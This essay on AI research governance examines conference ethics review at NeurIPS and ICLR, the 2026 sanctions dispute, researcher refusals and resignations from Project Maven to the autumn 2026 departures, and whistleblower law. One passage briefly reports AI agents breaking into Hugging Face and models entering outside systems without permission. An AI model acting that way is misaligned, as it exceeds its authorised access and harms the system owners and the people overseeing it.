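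Authors had little reason to try harder. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers, 37 of whom had submitted a paper. The vast majority of those 37 spent less than two hours on their broader impact statement, and more than three quarters believed it played no part in the decision. Almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge the statement. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued having to think about the question. The survey was small and voluntary, and it may have attracted people with strong opinions.

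The rules contributed to the confusion. NeurIPS told authors that it would not reject a paper solely because of its impact statement, but that it might reject a paper on ethical grounds. These rules are compatible, since a paper can be unethical whatever its statement contains, but authors could easily have missed the distinction.

In 2021 new organisers replaced the compulsory section with a checklist, because authors had asked for both more guidance and more flexibility. One question was whether authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society, which they could do anywhere in the paper. This removed some of the padding from papers with no foreseeable effects. The question also no longer covered benefits, which authors had been able to use to fill the space. But a checklist is also easier to answer without thinking, and nobody appears to have measured whether authors thought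 more or less about such effects than in 2020.

### Who gets flagged

From 2021, NeurIPS sent every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, including papers that were likely to fail on technical grounds. The organisers wanted the process to teach researchers something, as Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*. Technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The conference rejected one paper on ethical grounds and conditionally accepted eight, all of which met the conditions.

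This process depends on technical reviewers noticing the right papers, and evidence from 2021 suggests that they flagged papers almost haphazardly. In a peer-review experiment that year, NeurIPS gave the same 882 papers to two committees. Reviewers on one committee flagged 23 papers and those on the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. The other 39 would not have received ethics review if they had gone only to the committee that didn't flag them.

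Late in the process, the organisers searched the submissions for keywords and found more papers that reviewers should have flagged. Some used datasets whose creators had withdrawn them for ethical reasons, and others generated artificial faces or voices.

The ethics reviewers did not always agree with one another either. Of the papers that two of them read, both saw an ethical issue in about 39%, both saw none in about 35%, and they were split on the other 26%, according to the percentages Bengio and colleagues report. Some technical reviewers had flagged papers only because the results were poorly presented. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for the main conferences on language technology, has had a similar problem. Its *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* say that reviewers often flag a paper just because a section is missing.

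Conferences can organise the work in other ways. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) describes three:

- *Ordinary reviewers judge the ethics along with the science.* This is the simplest arrangement, but they may know little about ethics.
- *Area chairs, who supervise the reviewers, do it.* They are more senior, but may have too many papers to examine each one properly.
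- *A separate committee reads flagged papers.* Its members can include philosophers and privacy experts, but they see only the papers that someone has flagged, and they may delay the decision.

NeurIPS combines the first and the last of these.

### The rules in 2026

Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS give advice but do not decide whether a paper is accepted. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) describes the ordinary reviews by the programme committee as the "sole decision-making process" for accepting papers, and says the ethics review "is not a disciplinary or punitive process". The programme committee may reject a paper that grossly violates the conference's code of ethics, but this is rare. In past cases, the organisers gave the authors detailed advice and invited them to revise and resubmit the paper.

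The handbook for authors and reviewers, also from NeurIPS (2026), fills in the procedure:

1. Authors complete the checklist. An honest "no" is not usually a reason for rejection.
2. A technical reviewer or area chair flags a concern, for example about privacy, discrimination or human rights.
3. Ethics reviewers comment on the paper and suggest changes.
4. The authors can reply.
5. The programme committee takes all this into account and decides. In extreme cases the programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, however good the science is.

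NeurIPS can also impose heavier penalties on someone who breaks the code. It may withdraw a published paper, bar the person from reviewing, warn other conferences or inform the person's employer. Only the employer can discipline the researcher as a member of staff, so this part of a field-level rule still relies on an organisation to enforce it.

The code contains few absolute prohibitions. NeurIPS does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, or work that builds on or assists illegal activity. It "strongly" discourages work that people could use to deny others their liberty or privacy. Reviewers would probably flag a paper on predicting criminality from faces, and its authors would have to explain why they had no consent from the people in the photographs, but no rule would require the committee to reject it.

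*Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) explains that the conference did not make approval by a review board compulsory because access to boards varies greatly between countries. Under the current NeurIPS code, researchers who work directly with human participants must follow their institution's procedure, but if it has none they may use an informal one, such as a review by colleagues. The European machine learning conference ECML PKDD requires approval from an ethics board for any experiment on people or animals (*Ethics*, 2026). This stricter rule protects participants better, but may shut out researchers whose universities have no board.

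### Do flags change the research?

A conference can reject a paper, but the authors can then submit it elsewhere. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) tracked what happened to flagged papers after they were rejected or withdrawn. They used ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, because it publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. Of 47,893 submissions, 2,498 had been flagged by a reviewer, and 1,857 of those were rejected or withdrawn. The researchers traced 446 of these 1,857 papers to a later public version and compared the two versions by hand.

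| What changed in relation to the ethical concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| The methods, the procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The changes in the last group included removing names from data, obtaining consent, adding safety tests and restricting access to a dataset. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review history of 25 papers. Authors often conceded points while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. One of the three authors who agreed to an interview had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods largely unchanged, and compared peer review to a "coin flip".

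The 17% figure, which Nishi and colleagues call concerning, probably understates what ethics review can do. They counted every flag by a technical reviewer, and evidence from NeurIPS suggests that many flags are mistaken. In 2021, both ethics reviewers there found no real ethical problem in about a third of the flagged papers. If the same was true in this study, leaving the research unchanged was the right response for those papers. The study also covers only rejected or withdrawn papers, whose authors no longer had anything to gain by pleasing the reviewers. When acceptance depended on making changes, as it did for eight papers at NeurIPS in 2021, every set of authors made them.

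Nishi and colleagues also could not count authors who abandoned a project because of a flag, and they acknowledge that this may lead them to underestimate the effect of ethics review. The 17% could also be too high, because it may include authors who changed their methods for unrelated reasons. Either way, reviewers have far more influence over a paper before the decision than after it.

Nishi and colleagues propose that authors who resubmit a paper should tell the next conference, in confidence, about any earlier ethics flag and what they did about it. An independent ethics reviewer would then reassess the concern. This would give rejected authors a reason to address it, and those who thought the flag was mistaken could argue their case. The proposal would work only if several conferences adopted it, because otherwise authors could choose one that had not.

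### Objections and replies

Much of the criticism of conference review is about its timing. By the time reviewers see a paper, the authors have collected the data and run the experiments. They may also have put the paper online, as NeurIPS permits, and then rejecting it will not keep a dangerous method secret. Supporters can reply that authors still have decisions to make, such as whether to release their data and code. Nishi and colleagues would have researchers submit a short ethics plan before they do the work, as a condition of submitting the full paper later. This would amount to a review board for the whole field, with wider concerns and much more work than existing boards have.

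Ethics review already takes considerable work. NeurIPS received 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2020 (*Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025). In 2023, reviewers flagged 3.77% of submissions for ethics review (NeurIPS, 2023). At that rate, the 2025 conference would have had about 813 flagged papers. If two people read each paper and nobody read more than five, it would have needed about 325 ethics reviewers, most of them free during the same two weeks. In 2022 the organisers invited 328 people and 128 agreed. NeurIPS recruited 396 in 2023, so the task is feasible, but it depends on a great deal of unpaid work. ICLR reduced the work in 2023 by giving priority to papers that had a reasonable chance of acceptance.

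Finding enough people with the right knowledge is harder still. In 2021, NeurIPS had 92 volunteers with expertise in discrimination for the 34 papers flagged on that subject, but only 13 with legal expertise for the 28 papers flagged on legal issues. One author interviewed by Nishi and colleagues felt that computer scientists had focused on one aspect of the work rather than the whole. Matching volunteers to papers more closely would help. So would more guidance for technical reviewers, since in 2022 they flagged over 112 papers in the main part of the conference without giving a reason.

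Prunkl and colleagues also worry that if a computer scientist can deal with the ethics of a project in one paragraph, other researchers may conclude that the subject is easy, or that a project with an optimistic paragraph is safe. They fear that researchers who resent writing these paragraphs will come to resent ethics in general. They still think the 2020 experiment was worthwhile, because researchers know their own methods best and may foresee a misuse years before a regulator hears of it.

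Other critics object on grounds of academic freedom. When NeurIPS announced its first ethical rejections in December 2020, Pedro Domingos, a machine learning researcher at the University of Washington, called them alarming and asked how the conference would guard against ideological bias in the reviews. The worry is reasonable, given how often ethics reviewers disagree. A small group of volunteers with similar politics could, in principle, keep certain subjects out of the leading conferences.

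Defenders of conferences' power to reject papers on ethical grounds usually reply that it is narrow and that organisers seldom use it. NeurIPS rejected four papers on these grounds in 2020 and one from its main track in 2021. Rejected authors can still publish elsewhere. Medical journals have also long refused studies that lacked ethical approval. Luccioni and colleagues, who ran the 2022 ethics review process, were wary of penalties and preferred to educate authors. They noted that laws and ethical standards differ between countries.

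This restraint addresses the objection about freedom but weakens the review. If organisers almost never reject a paper for ethical reasons, authors have less to fear from ignoring the advice. Conditional acceptance is a reasonable compromise, because the authors can still publish their paper and the conference gets a specific change.

### Work that never reaches a conference

Company researchers do submit papers to conferences. In 2020, about 6% of accepted NeurIPS papers had only company authors, and another 32% had authors from both companies and universities. Google contributed to 13%. Conference rules also influence what companies and universities do internally. Luccioni and colleagues report that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford said the NeurIPS process helped prompt their own ethics reviews.

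But a company does not need a conference to release a product. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 had the longest impact statement of 2020, but reviewers could not have delayed the model's release, because OpenAI had opened its commercial service in June, before NeurIPS decided on the paper. In 2023, OpenAI published its own technical report on GPT-4 and withheld the model's size, training data and training method. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, with a six-month delay for strategically important papers on generative AI.

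Review boards have little power over companies either. The Common Rule mainly covers research that the US government funds or conducts, so a company that spends its own money is usually free to experiment on its customers. For a week in 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether happier or gloomier posts would affect their moods. Two of the three researchers had links to Cornell, but its review board decided the project was outside its remit because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. The journal *PNAS* published the study in 2014 and, after protests, added an editorial expression of concern.

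Facebook faced that criticism only because it published. If conferences and journals become much stricter, companies can keep their results to themselves, and outsiders will know less about what the companies are doing. Academics who need publications for their careers don't have that option. Conference rules therefore constrain university researchers more than frontier AI companies, even though the companies' models reach far more people.

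### The sanctions dispute of March 2026

A conference's rules apply to researchers from any company or university, but the organisation that runs the conference is itself subject to national law. NeurIPS, for example, belongs to a non-profit foundation in California, which has to obey American law.

On 23 March 2026 the foundation released its handbook for that year's conference. According to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), the handbook barred anyone representing an organisation under US sanctions from receiving "services", including peer review and publication. It linked to a government search tool that covers many sanctions lists. The Wire China found dozens of Chinese organisations in its database, including Megvii, one of the companies whose face-analysis software improved after the *Gender Shades* audit.

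The rule excluded all papers from listed companies regardless of their content, even if the research was harmless. A harmful paper from an unlisted company could still go to the reviewers.

Researchers objected at once. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) quotes Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, who refused to review papers that year and called the policy absurd. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) describes a stronger response from Chinese institutions. The China Computer Federation urged its members not to submit papers. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest body for scientists and engineers, announced that it would stop funding travel to the conference and would not recognise papers accepted there in 2026.

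NeurIPS reversed the policy later that day, Baptista reported for Reuters. NeurIPS (2026) explained on its website that a misunderstanding between the foundation and its lawyers had led it to link to far more restrictions than the law required it to follow. It apologised and wrote, "The responsibility for that error is ours as an organization." The corrected rule excluded only those on the US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, a narrower list often used against terrorists and drug traffickers.

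The boycott probably hurried the correction, though NeurIPS had good reason to fix a legal mistake anyway. Protest could not remove the rest of the rule, because the foundation must follow sanctions law even if it or its members consider the law unfair. Some researchers suggested moving the foundation out of the United States. That might help people excluded by American sanctions, but the conference would then have to follow another country's laws.

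Publishers had faced similar disputes before. In 2004 the US Treasury reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get government permission to edit papers from countries under embargo. In 2019 the IEEE restricted Huawei researchers' part in its activities, then lifted the restrictions after Chinese academics objected.

The Wire China reported in April that, even after the apology, the China Association for Science and Technology would not count NeurIPS 2026 papers when it assessed scientists' work. A Chinese researcher who had helped run the review process in earlier years said many colleagues had decided not to submit, because they feared for their careers. Chinese scientific bodies were meanwhile discussing how to make their own conferences more competitive.

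That also weakens the conference's ethics rules. The year before, by one analysis, China had overtaken the United States in the number of papers presented at NeurIPS, and Tsinghua University had replaced Google as the largest contributor. NeurIPS can influence those researchers because they want it to accept their papers. If a paper there no longer helps them get a job or promotion, they have much less reason to fear rejection.

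## Does it work when researchers refuse or resign?

The Chinese boycott put pressure on NeurIPS because the conference wanted Chinese researchers' papers. Researchers can put similar pressure on an employer, or on a whole line of research, by refusing to do the work. Three conditions decide how far this gets them:

1. *The people who refuse are hard to replace.* Their employer cannot quickly hire or train someone else.
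2. *Others honour the refusal.* Colleagues and job applicants who could do the work turn it down too.
3. *Outsiders cannot do the work.* No other company, laboratory or country has the skill, equipment and money to take over.

If only the first condition holds, the employer loses time. If the first two hold, that employer has to stop, but the work can move elsewhere. The work stops entirely only if all three hold.

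People who leave can also tell outsiders what they know. This may work even if they are easy to replace, because a single fact that outsiders couldn't get elsewhere may be enough.

### The gene-edited twins

Reich wants AI researchers to follow the example of biologists. Reich told Stanford HAI that Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, helped persuade her colleagues to adopt a moratorium on editing human eggs, sperm and embryos. When a researcher broke it, other scientists ostracised him at once and disinvited him from every professional meeting, no journal would publish his articles, and the Chinese government eventually imprisoned him.

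In March 2015, *A prudent path forward for genomic engineering and germline gene modification*, by Baltimore, Doudna and colleagues in *Science*, strongly discouraged attempts to create children with edited genes that they could pass on. That December, the organisers of an international summit in Washington said such attempts would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. But they supported laboratory research on embryos that would not be used for a pregnancy. Researchers in several countries have since edited embryos in the laboratory and kept their careers.

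In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. He still spoke at the second summit, in Hong Kong, that week, but its organisers called the work irresponsible, and more than 100 Chinese scientists signed a statement condemning it. No journal published his study of the twins, and his university dismissed him in January 2019.

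In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, and gave two colleagues shorter sentences. According to the state news agency Xinhua, the three were convicted of practising medicine illegally, since none was a qualified doctor, and had also forged ethics documents. The court therefore punished him for breaking medical licensing rules rather than for defying other scientists, and AI researchers do not need a licence.

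Other scientists' disapproval damaged He Jiankui's reputation and kept his results out of journals. The court imprisoned him, and the health authorities banned him for life from work in assisted reproduction. He opened a new laboratory in Beijing within a year of leaving prison in 2022, so ostracism alone would probably not have kept him out of research.

Neither sanction came in time to protect the twins or a third child, born in 2019. Several American scientists knew about the plan beforehand. Some advised him against it, but none warned the public.

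Almost every qualified scientist honoured the call for restraint, but the call failed on the third condition because the method was cheap and well known, and one small team with access to fertility patients was enough. China has since tightened its law, and from March 2021 anyone who implants an edited human embryo can go to prison for up to seven years in serious cases. Baylis and colleagues counted at least 70 countries with a ban in 2020.

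By the end of 2025 nobody else had announced such a birth. It is hard to say how much of this is due to scientists' norms and how much to the law. There was also little money to be made by breaking the rule. That may be changing, since the American start-up Preventive announced in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to study whether heritable editing can be made safe. From the beginning, AI companies have had far stronger commercial reasons to carry on.

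### Parnas and missile defence

In 1985 the US government was planning a system to shoot down nuclear missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars. The programme's managers offered David Parnas, a leading software engineer, $1,000 a day to join a panel on the computing the system would need. He resigned in June, soon after the panel started work, and explained why in eight short essays, published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985).

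Parnas had advised the US Navy for years and did not object to military work. He argued that nobody could make this particular software trustworthy:

1. The programmers could not know in advance what weapons and decoys the enemy would use.
2. Nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions without a nuclear war.
3. The software would therefore have to work the first time.
4. Large programs never do. Programmers make them reliable by correcting faults that appear in use, and a missile attack would be over before anyone could correct anything.

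The resignation achieved almost nothing as a withdrawal of labour. Other members of the panel stayed, and in December 1985 they reported that the computing was feasible if the designers chose a less centralised system. Parnas later recalled colleagues telling him that his resignation would not stop the programme. Thompson rejects this excuse that someone else would have done it anyway. Parnas replied that one person who refuses to drop litter doesn't get rid of litter either, but that nobody will get rid of it unless individuals refuse to drop it.

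Parnas's essays had more effect. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which grew out of an email discussion at a Xerox laboratory in California in 1981, was already campaigning against the use of computers in nuclear weapons systems. It helped organise public debates on missile defence and spread his argument among programmers and politicians. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment warned that missile defence software might fail catastrophically the first time it was used in battle.

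Thousands of scientists, including more than half the professors in the 20 leading American physics departments, also signed a pledge to refuse money from the programme. The programme still received more research proposals than it could fund, so the second condition was not met.

The government ended the initiative in 1993, after spending about $30 billion, and continued missile defence on a smaller scale under another name. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed and Congress had repeatedly cut the budget. The critics probably helped make the cuts easier to justify, but nobody can say how much they contributed.

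### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Defense Department began Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out objects in drone videos. Google was one of its suppliers. Many Google employees learned this only in early 2018. That April, more than 3,000 signed a letter to their chief executive saying Google should not be "in the business of war". More than 4,000 eventually signed, and about a dozen people resigned.

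On 1 June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. The first two conditions held well enough at Google. Machine learning specialists were scarce and in demand elsewhere, and Google depended much more on its staff than on a contract then worth a few million dollars a year.

The third condition was not met at all, because other companies took over, above all Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments. In 2024 the department gave Palantir a contract for the Maven system worth up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the limit to almost $1.3 billion. American forces have used Maven to help find targets for air strikes.

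The protest also led Google to make its promise on weapons, but the company dropped that promise in 2025 and was supplying the Defense Department again by May 2026. Google had become less tolerant of protest, too. In April 2024 it dismissed 28 employees after sit-ins against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. It then dismissed more employees and kept the contract.

The Maven protesters wanted their own company to stay out of the programme, and for several years it largely did. The programme still grew without them. Their refusal changed one organisation's conduct but had almost no effect on the rest of the field's, as Reich would predict.

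### The departures of autumn 2026

In the week of 7 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, mostly at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes. He said Anthropic's staff understood them well but were racing to build superintelligence first because they trusted nobody else to do it responsibly.

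The post had more than 115 million views within days. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received any of his shares in the company. This makes it harder to dismiss his warning as a way of raising Anthropic's value, although he still had shares in OpenAI. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep ahead of competitors, but feared it would because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His resignation is therefore better evidence of how an insider judged the risks than of any particular misconduct.

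Other researchers left for METR, which tests AI models. Joe Benton, who had led a safety research team at Anthropic, resigned about a week before Coxon. In Benton (2026), *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, he writes that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing, and that he wants to show that independent checks are possible. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team for METR too. 刘 (2026), in *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that Engels had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI.

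David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later, after three and a half years there. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". He wanted them to work with the rigour of a nuclear power plant, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports his view that this method "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

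None of these departures came close to meeting the three conditions. The companies employ many other researchers, and colleagues who agreed with Coxon stayed. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which works on making AI systems act as people intend. He wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, also publicly supported Coxon. Even if every researcher at one company had left, several other companies would still have been building similar systems.

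The effect also depends on who leaves. Coxon worked on training models, so Anthropic lost some capacity to build them. Benton, Engels and Robinson worked on safety, and a company can go on building models without safety researchers, possibly even faster.

### Should safety-minded staff leave?

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found modern AI, called on them to do so. In Bengio (2026), *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he addresses researchers he trained and others who built on his work. His argument runs roughly as follows:

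1. The companies are racing to build AI that can improve itself, and none of them knows how to control it.
2. Their safety teams are not slowing the race enough, because that work can conflict with the main aim of getting the next model released.
3. The companies' leaders speak about the danger but do too little, under pressure from shareholders and competitors.
4. Governments will probably not regulate in time.
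5. Safety researchers could do more good elsewhere, in organisations that don't have shareholders.

He rejects the argument that a less responsible company or country would build such systems first, because he thinks no company or country is ready to build them safely. He also admits that he played down warnings about his own research for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, and he suspects others are doing the same.

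Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, is one place such people could work. He writes that it needs more of them, and that Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to it. He therefore has an interest in the answer, but the money makes his advice more practical than it would have been a few years earlier.

He concedes that there are real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have "access to vastly more information and resources" than the public. This is a large concession, as OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra shows, because the company's own staff found the faults behind that decision by testing a model nobody outside could use. A contributor to the forum discussion *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked at OpenAI / Anthropic / Deepmind worked on safety?* makes the same point about access, and doubts that safety research at big companies is merely ceremonial.

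Less careful people may also replace the researchers who refuse or resign. Benton describes safety researchers who feel they must either carry on and risk taking part in enormous harm, or stop and let "less conscientious people take their place". If careful people are the most likely to answer Bengio's call, each company will be left with less careful staff. Someone who stays can also recruit like-minded colleagues, argue against a launch, and warn the public, as Hubinger and Marks did.

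Bengio's best reply is that staying changes people. He quotes Coxon's description of an "atmosphere of almost resignation" at work, in which people accept the race and try only to make their own part of it as safe as possible. They have access but do not use it to slow the company down. Their presence may also reassure customers and investors that the company is managed responsibly.

A researcher who can delay a launch, or who sees evidence that outsiders need, therefore gives up much more by leaving than someone whose warnings nobody acts on. Bengio's advice is most persuasive for people who improve the models' capabilities while telling themselves that this is good for safety, because leaving at least ends their direct contribution to the race.

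### What changed afterwards

The clearest change was in public attention. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that it surged after Coxon's post and that company heads increased it further by calling for a slowdown. Amodei published his essay on slowing down on 12 September, only days after the post. The timing suggests a connection, but his essay answered worries that had been growing for months, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models entered outside systems without permission.

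Several other developments look like results of the departures but had started earlier:

- *The training pauses.* Nolan reported on 9 September that OpenAI and Anthropic had already taken steps to pause some training while they investigated these incidents.
- *The request for a slowdown.* More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter in July asking for ways to slow the automated development of AI. Nearly all of them did this without resigning.
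- *Outside access.* METR began examining internal data at Anthropic in mid-August, before either Benton or Coxon left.

The recent cybersecurity incidents also added to the pressure for regulation. In October, 400 scientists, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, wrote a letter calling for an international regulator and for companies to make AI breaches public. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, connects the letter to the incidents.

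No company is known to have given up a line of work because of the departures. OpenAI had begun training a more powerful model on 28 August and was still working on new models in the autumn. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Development might have been even faster without the warnings, but there is no way to check.

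Benton and Engels can speak more freely now that they have moved outside the companies, but companies still decide much of what the public may see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the researchers could publish their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster.

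### Is researchers' leverage shrinking?

AI company employees can force a decision by threatening to resign, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023. After the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. He was back within five days. Nearly everyone had signed, and nobody could have rebuilt the company without them. They also had safe jobs to go to and shares to protect. But they were acting to restore a chief executive, and it would be much harder to get 90% of them to agree to slow down AI development.

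The power researchers have when they refuse or resign depends on companies needing people to do the work. In its October 2026 share filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. OpenAI said the same month that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

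The 90% figure does not mean that Anthropic could manage without 90% of its engineers. Suppose a project used to take 100 hours of writing code and 100 hours of deciding what to build and checking the result. If AI does 90% of the writing and none of the rest, people work 110 hours instead of 200. That 45% reduction is large, but only half the headline figure. The labour needed falls further as AI takes over more of the deciding and checking.

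For a while, the people who remain may become harder to replace. If a few dozen researchers direct thousands of agents, the company loses more when a researcher leaves, and fewer people have to agree to a collective refusal. According to Marks, the most senior employees are also the most worried about extinction. But they often have the most shares and the most reason to believe they are the right people to be in charge.

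Most employees are losing leverage because coding agents can take over from a programmer who leaves, which weakens the first two conditions. Researchers who intend to use their leverage to demand better safeguards will probably achieve more now than in a few years. Their knowledge of the company will give them leverage for longer than their labour will.

### Protection for people who speak up

Sharing that knowledge can be risky. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI parted ways with three safety researchers who, it said, had broken its rules on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). The public doesn't know what the information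 was, so it can't tell whether the researchers exposed a danger or just broke a reasonable rule.

In May 2024 Vox reported that people who left OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that spring, had refused to sign, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it would not enforce these terms. In June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies asked for an anonymous way to report dangers to boards, regulators and independent experts.

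Since then, lawmakers have met some of these demands.

| Law | Who is protected | Which reports are protected |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the law, reported to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people in the company |
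| EU whistleblower directive, which covers breaches of the AI Act from August 2026 | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches reported inside the company or to authorities, and to the public only in limited cases |
| US Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) | Employees of companies with publicly traded shares | Fraud against shareholders, reported to a manager, a federal agency or Congress |

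California also requires the largest developers to let these employees report anonymously through an internal channel and to update them monthly on their reports. The protection is still narrow. Coxon trained models, so he may not have counted as someone who manages safety risks. The law also does not cover posts on social media or list outside safety organisations among the permitted recipients of a report. Older Californian rules protect any employee who reports a suspected crime or breach of regulations to the authorities, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

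The Sarbanes-Oxley Act has covered Anthropic since its shares began trading in November 2026, if not before. An employee who believes the company is misleading investors about safety could use it, but one who only thinks an honestly described model is too dangerous could not. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and others introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect people throughout the industry who report AI dangers to the government, even if no law has been broken. Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025.

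These laws protect someone who reports a danger, but they give nobody the right to stop the work. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose such a right for military and surveillance uses of research. Universities, funders and other institutions would set up bodies with the power to block a transfer or deployment that met agreed criteria, such as a credible risk of breaking international law. Both experts and communities exposed to the technology would have votes, decisions could be appealed, and nobody could punish a researcher for refusing.

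Sahoo and colleagues support the idea with a simple model in which each institution chooses a level of restraint from 0 to 1 and loses funding to less careful competitors. With the values they assume, every institution settles at 0.15. Adding a veto raises restraint to whatever level the veto enforces, but only because they define it that way. The model illustrates why voluntary refusal is fragile, but it cannot show that a real veto would work, because it assumes that institutions would create one and obey it. A veto at Google would have ended its Maven contract, as the protest did, but Palantir could still have taken the work.
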